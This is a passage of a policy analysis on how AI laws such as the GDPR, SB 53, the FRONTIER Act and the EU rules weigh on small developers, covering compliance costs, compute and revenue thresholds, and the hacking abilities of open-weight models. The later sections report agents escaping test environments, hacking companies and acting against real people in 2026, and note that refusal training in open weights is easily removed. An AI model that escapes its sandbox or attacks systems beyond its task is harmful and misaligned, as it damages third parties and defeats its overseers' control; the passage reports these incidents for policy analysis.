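The GDPR has a lot in common with a use-based AI law. It took effect in May 2018 and applies to firms of any size that handle the personal data of people in the EU, wherever the firm is based. It requires records, security and, for risky uses, a written assessment. Violations can lead to large fines, and in 2018 it was unclear how regulators would interpret the law.

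Even for this law, surveys that asked businesses what they had spent got very different answers. Renda and colleagues collected several of these surveys. In a 2018 survey in Dublin, nine out of ten SMEs spent €5,000. In a 2019 survey of small businesses, 51% spent between €1,000 and €50,000 and 18% spent more. In a 2020 report by DataGrail, which sells privacy software, 74% of SMEs had spent more than $100,000. Economists have learned more by studying what companies did.

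In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, a 2022 working paper, Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel followed 4.1 million apps in the Google Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They found that about a third of the available apps disappeared because of the GDPR, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of the app market, they estimated that in the long run the law reduced both app use and the value consumers get from apps by about a third.

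The missing new apps account for much of that loss. Nobody can tell in advance which apps will succeed, so a rule that deters half of all new apps also deters some that millions of people would have used. This is the best available evidence on firms that never start, which surveys cannot reach. But because apps are sold worldwide, there is no unaffected group to compare them with, and a before-and-after comparison cannot easily separate the GDPR's effects from those of other changes in Google's store.

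*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, a 2018 working paper by Jia, Jin and Wagman, compares investment in young technology companies in the EU and the US before and after GDPR took effect in May 2018. Relative to the US, the EU had 17.6% fewer deals each week afterwards, and the average deal raised 39.6% less money. For a startup that depends on investors' money, this could matter more than any compliance bill. But the paper appeared in November 2018, so it covers only a few months of the new law. Some investors may have been waiting to see how strict it would be. American venture funding may also have been growing faster for other reasons, which would make the effect look larger.

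In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg tracked which outside technology suppliers more than 27,000 websites used for purposes such as advertising and measuring traffic. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the websites used 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. Both overall changes had disappeared by the end of 2018, but an effect persisted among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely.

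A study that stopped in June 2018 would have found a clear loss for small suppliers, and one that started in 2019 might have missed it. Yet a small supplier can go bankrupt in six months, and it won't come back when its customers do. (Whether safety rules entrench large companies more generally is a separate question.)

In *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2024), Frey and Presidente compared companies that depended heavily on EU customers with those that did not, across 61 countries and 34 industries. After the GDPR took effect, the profits of the exposed companies fell by 8% and their sales by 2%. The profits of small technology companies fell by almost twice the average percentage, while large technology companies were relatively unaffected.

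Profits seem to have fallen more because of higher costs than because of lost customers. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, a 2024 working paper by Demirer, Jiménez Hernández, Li and Peng, examines one of those costs using seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider. Compared with similar American firms, EU firms reduced their data storage by 26% and processing by 15%. The paper estimates that the GDPR had the same effect as a 20% increase in the price of data. For a firm that spends 5% of its budget on data, such an increase would raise total costs by 1%.

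### What carries over to AI

The AI Act will affect far fewer companies than the GDPR. Almost every business in Europe holds personal data, whereas the Commission expects 5% to 15% of AI systems to be high-risk. Findings about the GDPR's effect on the whole economy, such as a third of all apps disappearing, therefore can't be applied to the AI Act. The burden on each affected company may well be heavier, though, because the maker of a hiring tool has to finish a long list of work before selling it, while the GDPR mostly lets a company start selling without a comparable procedure.

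The GDPR and the AI Act also impose different kinds of cost. The GDPR made data more expensive to hold, so companies held less. The AI Act's costs are mainly fixed for each product, so a company cannot reduce them much by using a little less AI. It can avoid them by dropping the product or staying out of the listed uses, and some companies told Renda and colleagues that they might do so. The findings on new apps are therefore probably a better guide to AI than those on data storage. Those findings still need some adjustment, because a hobbyist may abandon a free app over a few hours of paperwork, while a startup with paying customers has a reason to carry on.

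An AI law's effects on small developers are likely to look worse in the first months than in later years. Customers may drop small suppliers while they work out what the rules mean, and investors may hold back. Good guidance before the law takes effect could prevent some of this, which is another reason to have the EU's standards ready by December 2027. The GDPR is a poor guide to the effects of frontier-safety laws, because those laws apply to a handful of developers and concern rare disasters.

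These studies also measure the laws' costs without measuring their intended benefits. Janssen and colleagues count a lost app as a loss to its users, and put no value on the privacy those users gained. Some of the apps may have been collecting and selling people's locations, in which case removing them was part of the law's purpose. Similarly, if a company profited from using data without permission, Frey and Presidente's figures would include the loss of that profit as a cost of the GDPR.

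The problem will be the same with hiring tools. Suppose a startup tests its tool, finds that it marks down women who took career breaks, and spends €50,000 fixing it. Its accounts and any survey of compliance costs will include the €50,000 but not the benefit to the women who then get interviews, most of whom will never know that the tool would have rejected them.

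## Which developers the frontier-safety laws cover, and what exemptions do

Small developers' compliance costs come almost entirely from laws on how AI is used. Frontier-safety laws in the United States apply only to developers of general models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and they reserve their most expensive duties for developers that also have a lot of money. Most companies could not afford a training run of that size. An Nvidia B300 chip working at 40% of its maximum speed performs about 10^15 operations per second, so the run would take nearly 28 million chip-hours, or about $110 million at an assumed price of $4 per chip-hour.

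The EU's rules for general-purpose models have a much lower threshold and apply regardless of the developer's size, so they are more likely to cover a small company.

| Rule | Thresholds | Duties of every covered developer | Extra duties above the higher thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 10^26 operations; "large" above $500 million revenue a year | Report on each new model; incident reports within 15 days; no retaliation against whistleblowers | Safety framework; published risk assessments; summaries of risks from internal use |
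| New York RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, from January 2027 | Same as California | Report on each new model; incident reports within 72 hours | Safety framework; registration with a state office |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same pattern as California | Same pattern as California | Yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text (a bill) | 10^26 operations; two higher tiers by revenue and AI spending | Report on each new model; incident reports within 72 hours; emergency orders | Large: safety framework, yearly audit, registration. Very large: also continuous outside assessment |
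| FRONTIER Act, November 2026 revisions (proposed) | Full text unpublished on November 29 | Wider incident reporting | Disclosure and audits where AI systems build new models |
| EU rules for general-purpose models, in force since August 2025 | About 10^23 operations; systemic risk above 10^25 | Documentation; information for customers; copyright policy; summary of training data | Testing; risk reduction; incident reports; security |

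Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers, according to Tam. The FRONTIER Act has been before the House Energy and Commerce Committee since July 23 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

### Duties that come with compute alone

SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a short report with each new frontier model, giving the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the company. Most of this is probably on the product page already. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state and may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a violation, but the fines don't apply to smaller ones, and New York's fines are also aimed at large developers. A small frontier developer therefore has duties in both states but faces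 little penalty for neglecting them.

The July text of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would set a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for any frontier developer and count each day as a separate violation. A startup that published its report 20 days late could in theory owe $20 million. A court would presumably order much less, but the bill, unlike the EU's AI Act, has no lower cap for small companies.

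The federal bill also defines a critical safety incident more broadly. In California, theft of a model's weights or loss of control over the model counts only if somebody dies or is injured, a condition the FRONTIER Act drops. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a July 2026 commentary from an organization called Canary, interprets "loss of control" as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment, and calls for a definition that settles the point. If that reading is right, a small team that tests its models rigorously would file more reports than one that hardly tests.

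The report on each new model would have to list any assessments of catastrophic risk that the developer made under its safety framework. But only large developers need a framework, so a smaller developer could comply with a report that doesn't mention catastrophic risk.

Every frontier developer would also be subject to emergency orders. In its *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July bill, Rep. Trahan's office says the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days. A lab that spends $10 million a month would spend about $15 million in that time, possibly with nothing to sell. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

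The biggest companies are the most likely to face such orders. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the bill requires only the outside organizations that assess very large developers to refer an imminent risk to the Secretary. For other developers, officials would have to spot the danger in an incident report.

### Duties that depend on money

California and New York treat a frontier developer as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. It must also include its risk assessments in the report on each model and tell the state about risks from models it uses only internally.

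The FRONTIER Act's middle tier covers frontier developers that, over the past 36 months, had more than $50 million in total revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The revenue condition averages less than $17 million a year, about a thirtieth of California's revenue threshold. The spending condition averages $333 million a year and is almost the only thing that keeps small developers out. A developer in this tier would also register with the Commerce Department, pay a fee, and hire an auditor every year to check whether it follows its own framework.

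The top tier covers developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. *Congress moves at tech pace* puts about five companies in it. Each would have to retain a licensed organization to judge whether its precautions are adequate, as well as whether it follows them, and to report to the government at least every six months. The duties are cumulative, so a very large developer would have both the yearly audit and the continuous assessment.

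An earlier draft by the bill's two main authors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, set a single threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace* objects that under this draft a lab with plenty of capital but no revenue could train frontier models without any obligations. In July, Obernolte and Trahan added the basic tier and began to count spending.

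Trahan published a summary of further changes on November 19. The new version would leave stronger state laws in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also widen incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte has not signed on to the new version.

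Two rival proposals go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, which would put government evaluators inside AI companies, and the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Waiting for approval would be hardest on a company with only one product. The effect on small developers depends on where the MONITOR Act sets its threshold for coverage.

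### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a model counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can either produce language or turn text into images or video. At the prices assumed above, 10^23 operations cost about $110,000, which many startups can afford.

The provider of such a model has to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. An open-source provider is exempt from the first two duties, but only if its weights, architecture and instructions for use are public and anyone may use, change and redistribute the model. Under the guidelines, a model does not qualify if its licence forbids commercial use or if the developer charges for it, so a volunteer who bans commercial use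 on principle may lose the exemption.

The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. The provider must test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. The open-source exemption does not apply to these models. A provider can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk even though it exceeds the threshold, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

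Because the Act's threshold doesn't depend on company size, Arcee, which has about 30 employees, could end up with the same list of duties in Europe as Google. Its Trinity Large model probably took fewer than 10^25 operations to train, but a somewhat larger successor would exceed that threshold. The Act's preamble calls for simpler ways for small companies to comply, which may help with the paperwork but not much with the testing.

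Developers who modify somebody else's model mostly escape. Under the guidelines, they become providers themselves only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. The rule is easier to grasp in terms of training data. Models train on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and as a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Fine-tuning normally leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so the share of compute is the same as the share of tokens. If the original model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, a developer would have to fine-tune it on more than 5 trillion to become a provider. For an ordinary model, the new provider's duties then cover only the modification.

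### Four developers

| Developer | American laws and the July FRONTIER Act | EU rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist who fine-tunes an open model | No duties | No duties |
| Biology startup that trains its own model | No duties | Normally none |
| Well-funded lab with little revenue and a model above 10^26 | Basic duties only | All duties, if it offers the model in the EU |
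| Large lab | All duties | All duties |

If the hobbyist fine-tunes on 100 million tokens, which is a lot for one person, that is 1/50,000 of the 5 trillion tokens in the example.

American law could become less clear for hobbyists who fine-tune open models as those models grow. The FRONTIER Act adds the compute used in any later fine-tuning to that of the original training run. If the original model took more than 10^26 operations, the hobbyist's fine-tuned version would seem to be a frontier model too. The hobbyist is probably still not a frontier developer, since that term covers an entity that trained the model with that much compute, though one more sentence in the bill would settle the matter.

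The biology startup EvolutionaryScale is exempt because its protein model ESM3, released in 2024, is too small and too specialized. Training it took about 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the American threshold. More training compute would not have brought it under these laws, because the American definitions cover only models that train on broad data and can do a wide range of tasks. The EU's definition also requires a general model. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had a lower threshold for biology, requiring developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences if they used more than 10^23 operations. ESM3 was well above that threshold, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

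*Congress moves at tech pace* gives Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever's company, as its example of a rich lab with little revenue, and puts its value at $32 billion. The July bill only partly closes the gap for such labs, contrary to the commentary's claim, because the large tier requires both revenue and spending. A lab with no sales stays in the basic tier even if it spends $10 billion.

A lab that never releases its model would have even fewer obligations. The FRONTIER Act requires a report only when a developer makes a model available to others, and only large developers have to send the government summaries of risks from internal use. The lab would have to report critical incidents and obey emergency orders, but it could build a very powerful model without publishing anything. The EU's rules would not change this, because they generally apply only once a provider puts a model on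 the market.

New York lawmakers created a similar gap by amending their law. The version they passed in 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models, regardless of revenue. The March 2026 amendment replaced this condition with California's revenue threshold.

The revenue condition seems to protect nobody who needs it, because a company that can spend $1 billion in three years can pay for an audit. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework would cover developers of very large models if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly AI research spending exceeds $1 billion. Congress could bring a company that spends heavily but earns little into the large tier by likewise requiring either test instead of both.

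The large lab has every duty in both columns, but they take up a small part of its budget. If audits, outside assessment and extra staff came to $30 million a year, that would be less than 1% of the average of $3.3 billion a year that the smallest developer in the FRONTIER Act's top tier spends on AI. Large labs may face some of that cost even if Congress passes no law. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31.

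### SB 1047 and the governor's veto

California's legislature first tried to regulate frontier models in 2024 with SB 1047. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It also covered fine-tuned versions of those models if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. It had no revenue condition, so a rich lab without customers would have had the same duties as Google. Both would have had to be able to shut the model down, write a safety protocol, get an outside audit every year, and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

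Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. "Smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous," he wrote in his veto message.

Newsom's argument that small models can be just as dangerous is an odd reason for having no law at all. The obvious remedy is to cover some small models too, which would have been far worse for small developers than SB 1047. Newsom also worried about holding back innovation. Exactly one year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold and limits its main duties to developers above a revenue threshold, so his objection about small models applies to it with more force. But SB 53 demands less than SB 1047 did, with no general duty of care and no audits. It mainly requires developers to publish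 what they do.

Size exemptions do have the weakness raised in the veto. They keep a law's costs low for small developers on the assumption that those developers are not the dangerous ones. The biology startup is exempt under every law in the table without anyone having to examine its model.

### The jump at a threshold

An exemption spares the firms below a threshold, but it also gives them a reason to stay there. If crossing the line adds a fixed cost F, and each extra sale brings in k minus a compliance cost of v, then:

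extra sales needed to make up for crossing = F / (k − v)

For the invented ten-person firm, F is $150,000 and k − v is $40,000. If its exemption ended at 60 customers, the firm would need four more customers to be as well off as before. If it expected to win only two or three more, it would do better to turn them away. A firm with 12 customers would have to grow by a third to add the same four.

France provides the best evidence that firms respond to such a jump. Many French labor rules start when a firm reaches 50 employees, including duties to set up a works council and a safety committee. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found that they clustered just below that threshold. They estimated that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labor. Workers lost the most,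 while small firms gained overall because they kept their exemption and larger competitors hired less.

Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen studied the same threshold in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023). The share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below 50 employees. When demand for their products rises, firms near the threshold also innovate less in response than other firms do, presumably because growing would end their exemption. Aghion and colleagues estimate that the rules reduce innovation in France by about 5%. Nearly all of the lost innovation is minor improvements, and the firms that do innovate are more likely to attempt something radical.

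Some of the pile-up of firms at 49 employees may come from underreporting. In 2022, Askenazy, Breda and colleagues compared different records of French firms' headcounts and argued that many firms declaring 49 employees have more. If so, these firms are evading the rules without giving up much growth, and the economic damage is smaller than the pile-up suggests. The estimates also leave out much of what workers may gain from a works council or a safety committee.

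The French evidence applies well to exemptions with a low threshold. Colorado's 2024 act would have exempted employers with fewer than 50 staff, the same threshold as in France. The French evidence also fits the finding by Trebbi and colleagues that mid-sized American firms bear the heaviest burden.

A $500 million revenue threshold is unlikely to make an AI lab hold back its growth. If the heavier duties cost $3 million a year and a lab keeps 50 cents of each extra dollar it earns, it needs $6 million in additional revenue to cover them, which is about 1% growth. A lab could not easily stay under the threshold by splitting itself up, either, because the laws count affiliates together.

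Compute is much easier to adjust. A developer that plans a run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations can stop at 9.9 × 10^25 and lose very little capability. Companies at the frontier want far more compute than that, so they will not limit their runs to stay under the threshold. A company just behind them might, particularly under the EU's rules, where an open-source developer that crosses 10^25 also loses its exemption.

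### When an exemption is efficient

Brock and Evans worked out the theory of such exemptions in *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering* (1985). They start from the premise that regulating a firm imposes costs on the firm and on the officials who supervise it, and that these costs hardly depend on the firm's size. Treating every firm alike is therefore wasteful when some firms do so little harm that preventing it costs more than it is worth. But a lighter rule also attracts business to the firms that qualify, and officials should weigh the harm this causes against the savings.

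In a simple version, a rule prevents harm worth h for each customer, the firm has q customers, and supervision costs the government A. Leaving aside v, exempting the firm makes sense if:

h × q < F + A

If testing a hiring tool prevents $8,000 of harm per customer each year, F is $150,000, and A is $10,000, the law should exempt developers with fewer than 20 customers. It would cover the hypothetical ten-person firm, which has 60 customers, but not a two-person startup with 11.

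This condition concerns a developer's customers, not its employees, so an exemption based on headcount would not match it. An exemption based on the number of applicants would correspond to the harm much better, although a developer might not know that number.

This reasoning does not hold for catastrophic risk, where sales are a poor guide to the possible harm, so h × q is the wrong measure. The remaining option is to base exemptions on compute, which works only to the extent that compute correlates with danger.

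Frontier-safety laws can still use revenue thresholds to determine who must pay for an expensive audit, and compute thresholds to determine who must report an incident. California's law and the FRONTIER Act divide their duties roughly this way. But if an exempt developer has a dangerous model, the model still needs testing, and someone else may have to pay for it.

### How thresholds age

A fixed compute threshold becomes easier to reach every year. If the price of an operation halves every two and a half years, a training run that costs $110 million today will cost about $28 million in five years and $7 million in ten. The basic tier of the FRONTIER Act, which has no revenue condition, would then cover companies that nobody considers frontier developers.

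In October, David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected to the threshold of 10^25 operations in a bill that Anthropic had drafted. He predicted that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post shown in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He is right about the compute, since Epoch AI had already counted 33 models at or above that level by mid-2025. But if the bill keeps the conditions in Anthropic's framework, the law would cover a startup only if it also had $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. Arcee's next model could cross 10^25 while the company remained far below both figures.

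Dollar thresholds also become outdated, though more slowly. At 3% annual inflation, $500 million in ten years will be worth about $370 million in today's money.

Better training methods can bring capable models below a compute threshold. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace continues, a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 operations to train today will need only 10^25 in a little over two years. It would then be exempt in California, although it could do everything the legislature was worried about.

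Whether a threshold should go up or down depends on its purpose. A law meant to cover only the leading companies has to raise its threshold as everyone uses more compute. A law meant to cover every model above a certain level of danger may have to lower it, even though this brings in smaller developers. Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, describes the first purpose in a statement published by Capitol Releases, saying that the bill focuses "only on the handful of companies" building the most powerful models.

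Under the July text, the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security must set the thresholds so that they cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest. The Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years and take more efficient training methods into account. But the bill only allows the compute, revenue and spending thresholds to be raised, so the Under Secretary could not lower them to cover smaller developers whose activities came to present catastrophic risk.

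This guarantee is valuable to small developers because they can plan a training run knowing that no official can lower the threshold to cover them, and that they will get at least 180 days' notice of any change. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission amend its compute threshold in either direction. SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the compute figure from 2027, but would have kept the $100 million cost condition to protect smaller developers.

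Because of the guarantee, officials could not respond if smaller models turned out to be dangerous. Under the July text, if a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations proved able to help build a biological weapon, Congress would have to pass another law to cover its developer. The Secretary of Commerce could not use an emergency order in the meantime, because those orders apply only to frontier models. *Congress moves at tech pace* asks Congress to let officials lower the compute threshold instead of raising it, but that would leave the first kind of ageing unsolved. Officials need to be able to do both, perhaps with a longer notice period for a reduction.

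## Whether small developers can cause large-scale harm

An exemption is safe only if the developers it covers can't cause large-scale harm. Few small developers can afford the training runs of leading developers, but they could still get a dangerous model without them. They might train a similar model later, when it costs much less, train one on a stronger model's answers, adapt a model whose weights are public, or build a specialized model for biology.

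### The falling cost of training

The eight-month halving time for training compute that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated is at the cautious end of the estimates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, compares it with two similar figures. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that efficiency improves about fourfold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, put it at about threefold. However, Gundlach and colleagues studied the cost of running models, which is a poor guide to what a newcomer would pay to train one, so the agreement is weaker support than it appears.

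*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published in December 2025 by MIRI, a research institute that campaigns for strict limits on AI, estimates much faster progress. For each level of ability, it measures how fast the minimum training compute used to reach that level fell as new models came out. The median fall is 16-fold a year, and an average using weights the author chose by judgment is 60-fold.

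At the chip prices assumed earlier, 10^26 operations cost about $110 million and 10^24 cost about $1.1 million. Many startups with investors could afford the smaller amount. The estimates differ widely on when a model as capable as today's $110 million one will cost $1.1 million, even if chips get no cheaper.

| Estimate | Fall in compute per year | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8-fold | 53 months |
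| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 20 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 13 months |

A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* thought 60-fold progress per year was too high an estimate and threefold too low, which seems about right. A cheap new model can match an older one's test scores without matching everything the older one could do, so dangerous abilities will probably become affordable later than the fast estimates imply.

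Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the growth in compute for frontier language models at about fivefold a year, so a startup that matches today's frontier in 20 months will be well behind the leading developers by then. That lag protects the public only if the newer models, or the extra time, give defenders a way to counter what today's frontier models can do.

### Copying a stronger model

Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, can be very cheap. DeepSeek trained one model on examples from a larger DeepSeek model, and the final training run cost perhaps $1,000.

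On July 22, 2026, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build its new model, Kimi K3. Exame's *'Imposto sobre IA'* (2026) reports that Moonshot had not responded. Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* reports that some experts doubt the accusation. Amodei wrote in a July statement for Anthropic that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier but can't take them past it. He has a commercial interest, since others are accused of copying his company's models.

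Distillation may also copy dangerous skills less well than ordinary ones. Kimi K3 did poorly at the hardest hacking tasks, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could be the reason. If a closed model refuses to write an attack, a developer distilling it gets no example to train on. This is only a hypothesis, and Moonshot may have spent less effort on hacking skills. If distillation is the reason, the safeguards on the largest models also limit what smaller developers can get from them.

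### Adapting a model that anyone can download

For most small developers, the easiest way to get a capable model is to adapt an open-weight one, because someone else has already paid for the training. The danger depends on how far the best open-weight models trail the closed ones.

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed models at hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 short tasks and a few simulated company networks that the model had to break into by itself. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models from four months earlier. On the networks, it matched a closed model from almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because there were so few networks.

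In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a similar lag for hacking, using Z.ai's later GLM-5.3. Epoch AI found a shorter lag for general ability. *How far behind are open models* compared models on 17 tests and found a longer lag on those with private questions. Developers can't tune a model to questions they haven't seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

| Measurement | Lag behind closed models |
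|---|---|
| AISI, hacking, models released January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI, hacking, July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, general ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, private tests | 8–10 months |

The British and American governments jointly tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot released its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it much less capable at hacking than the best closed models, but more capable than GLM-5.2. CAISI had judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it was released.

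In one test, the models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, while the best closed models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

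Kimi K3 completed the whole attack on the simulated network in one of its ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once somebody gives it a way in. The simulated network had no defenders watching it, so a real one would be harder to attack. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any part of the attack.

Moonshot took more care with the successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, removing hacking-related data from its training, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without this precaution, but it still did better than Kimi K3. Moonshot released the weights on November 4, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*. Neither institute is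 known to have published an evaluation of the model.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is one of the few precautions that still work after a developer releases a model's weights. A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse, block users and withdraw the model, none of which it can do with a copy on somebody else's computer. A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but AISI notes that anyone with the weights can often undo this training easily. A small developer can therefore end up distributing a capable model without safeguards, either on purpose or as a side effect of fine-tuning it for something else.

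The running costs are also low enough for one person to afford, and that person would not need to train a model. On AISI's simulated network, one attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro was much less capable. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users.

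The top models, such as Kimi K3 with its 2.8 trillion parameters, are still far too large for a home computer. But Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier's performance within a year. All these lags measure how soon a small developer receives an ability from a larger company such as Moonshot or Z.ai. They are weak evidence of how soon it could create one itself.

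### Specialized models for biology

Biology is the field where a small organization is most likely to produce something new. One example is EvolutionaryScale's ESM3. Another is Evo 2, a model that reads and writes DNA sequences, which the non-profit Arc Institute released with open weights in 2025. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion DNA letters. By the rule of thumb for training compute, its training took roughly 2 × 10^24 operations, or 2% of the American threshold.

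In September 2025, researchers at Arc and Stanford reported that they had used models of this family to design whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested nearly 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. These viruses are harmless to people, and Arc had excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data. That was a sensible precaution, but others can train an open-weight model further on other data.

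A pathogen designed on a computer can't cause an outbreak until somebody makes it, which takes a laboratory, practical skill and usually DNA from a supplier. Many suppliers screen their orders. A specialized model mostly helps people who already have the skill, whereas a general model might guide a beginner through the practical steps. It is hard to say how much either kind of model adds to what an expert could do without it.

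A regulator can learn almost nothing about how dangerous a protein model is from its training compute, because a harmless model and a dangerous one could take the same amount to train.

### The largest labs usually get there first

The best argument for exempting small developers is that dangerous abilities appear first at larger ones. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. Kimi K3, released three months later, was still far behind the best closed models. Governments can therefore watch a handful of companies and learn roughly what everyone else will be able to do some months later.

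AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare. They can use the strongest closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Whether four to seven months is enough depends on the threat. A software company can often repair a flaw within weeks, though the Firefox result shows that attackers may use the repair itself as a guide before users have installed it. Hospitals and small firms with old software take much longer. In biology, Anthropic's statement says that defending against a new pandemic virus would take several years at best, so a seven-month lag would help very little.

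The lag is also short compared with the time it takes to change a law. The July text of the FRONTIER Act requires 180 days' notice for a new threshold, which is about as long as the lag.

This argument doesn't work for specialized biology models, because a larger lab won't necessarily have built the same thing first. Arc's work, for example, was new at the time.

### Where the incidents of 2026 came from

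The serious incidents of 2026 also involved large developers. In July, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face. Lau and colleagues report that one of the two models behind the agent was an unreleased prototype, that OpenAI had deliberately left its safeguards off for the test, and that the agent also compromised a client of another company, Modal. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during security tests. In a routine AISI test, agents running on one of Anthropic's models took sustained action against real people and organizations.

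No small developer trained any of these models, so a law aimed at small developers would not have prevented any of the incidents. This supports the frontier-safety laws' focus on large developers.

But the record is short, and it favors small developers for reasons that may not last. Until recently, only a few closed models could carry out an attack like this, so only their developers and testers could have this kind of accident. Now that Kimi K3 can occasionally complete a simulated attack, a ten-person company that runs it as an agent without proper isolation could have a similar accident. The company might never notice, and it would have no safety team to publish a report. Small organizations can also contribute to large developers' accidents. Anthropic attributed its incident to a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which left the test environment connected to the internet.

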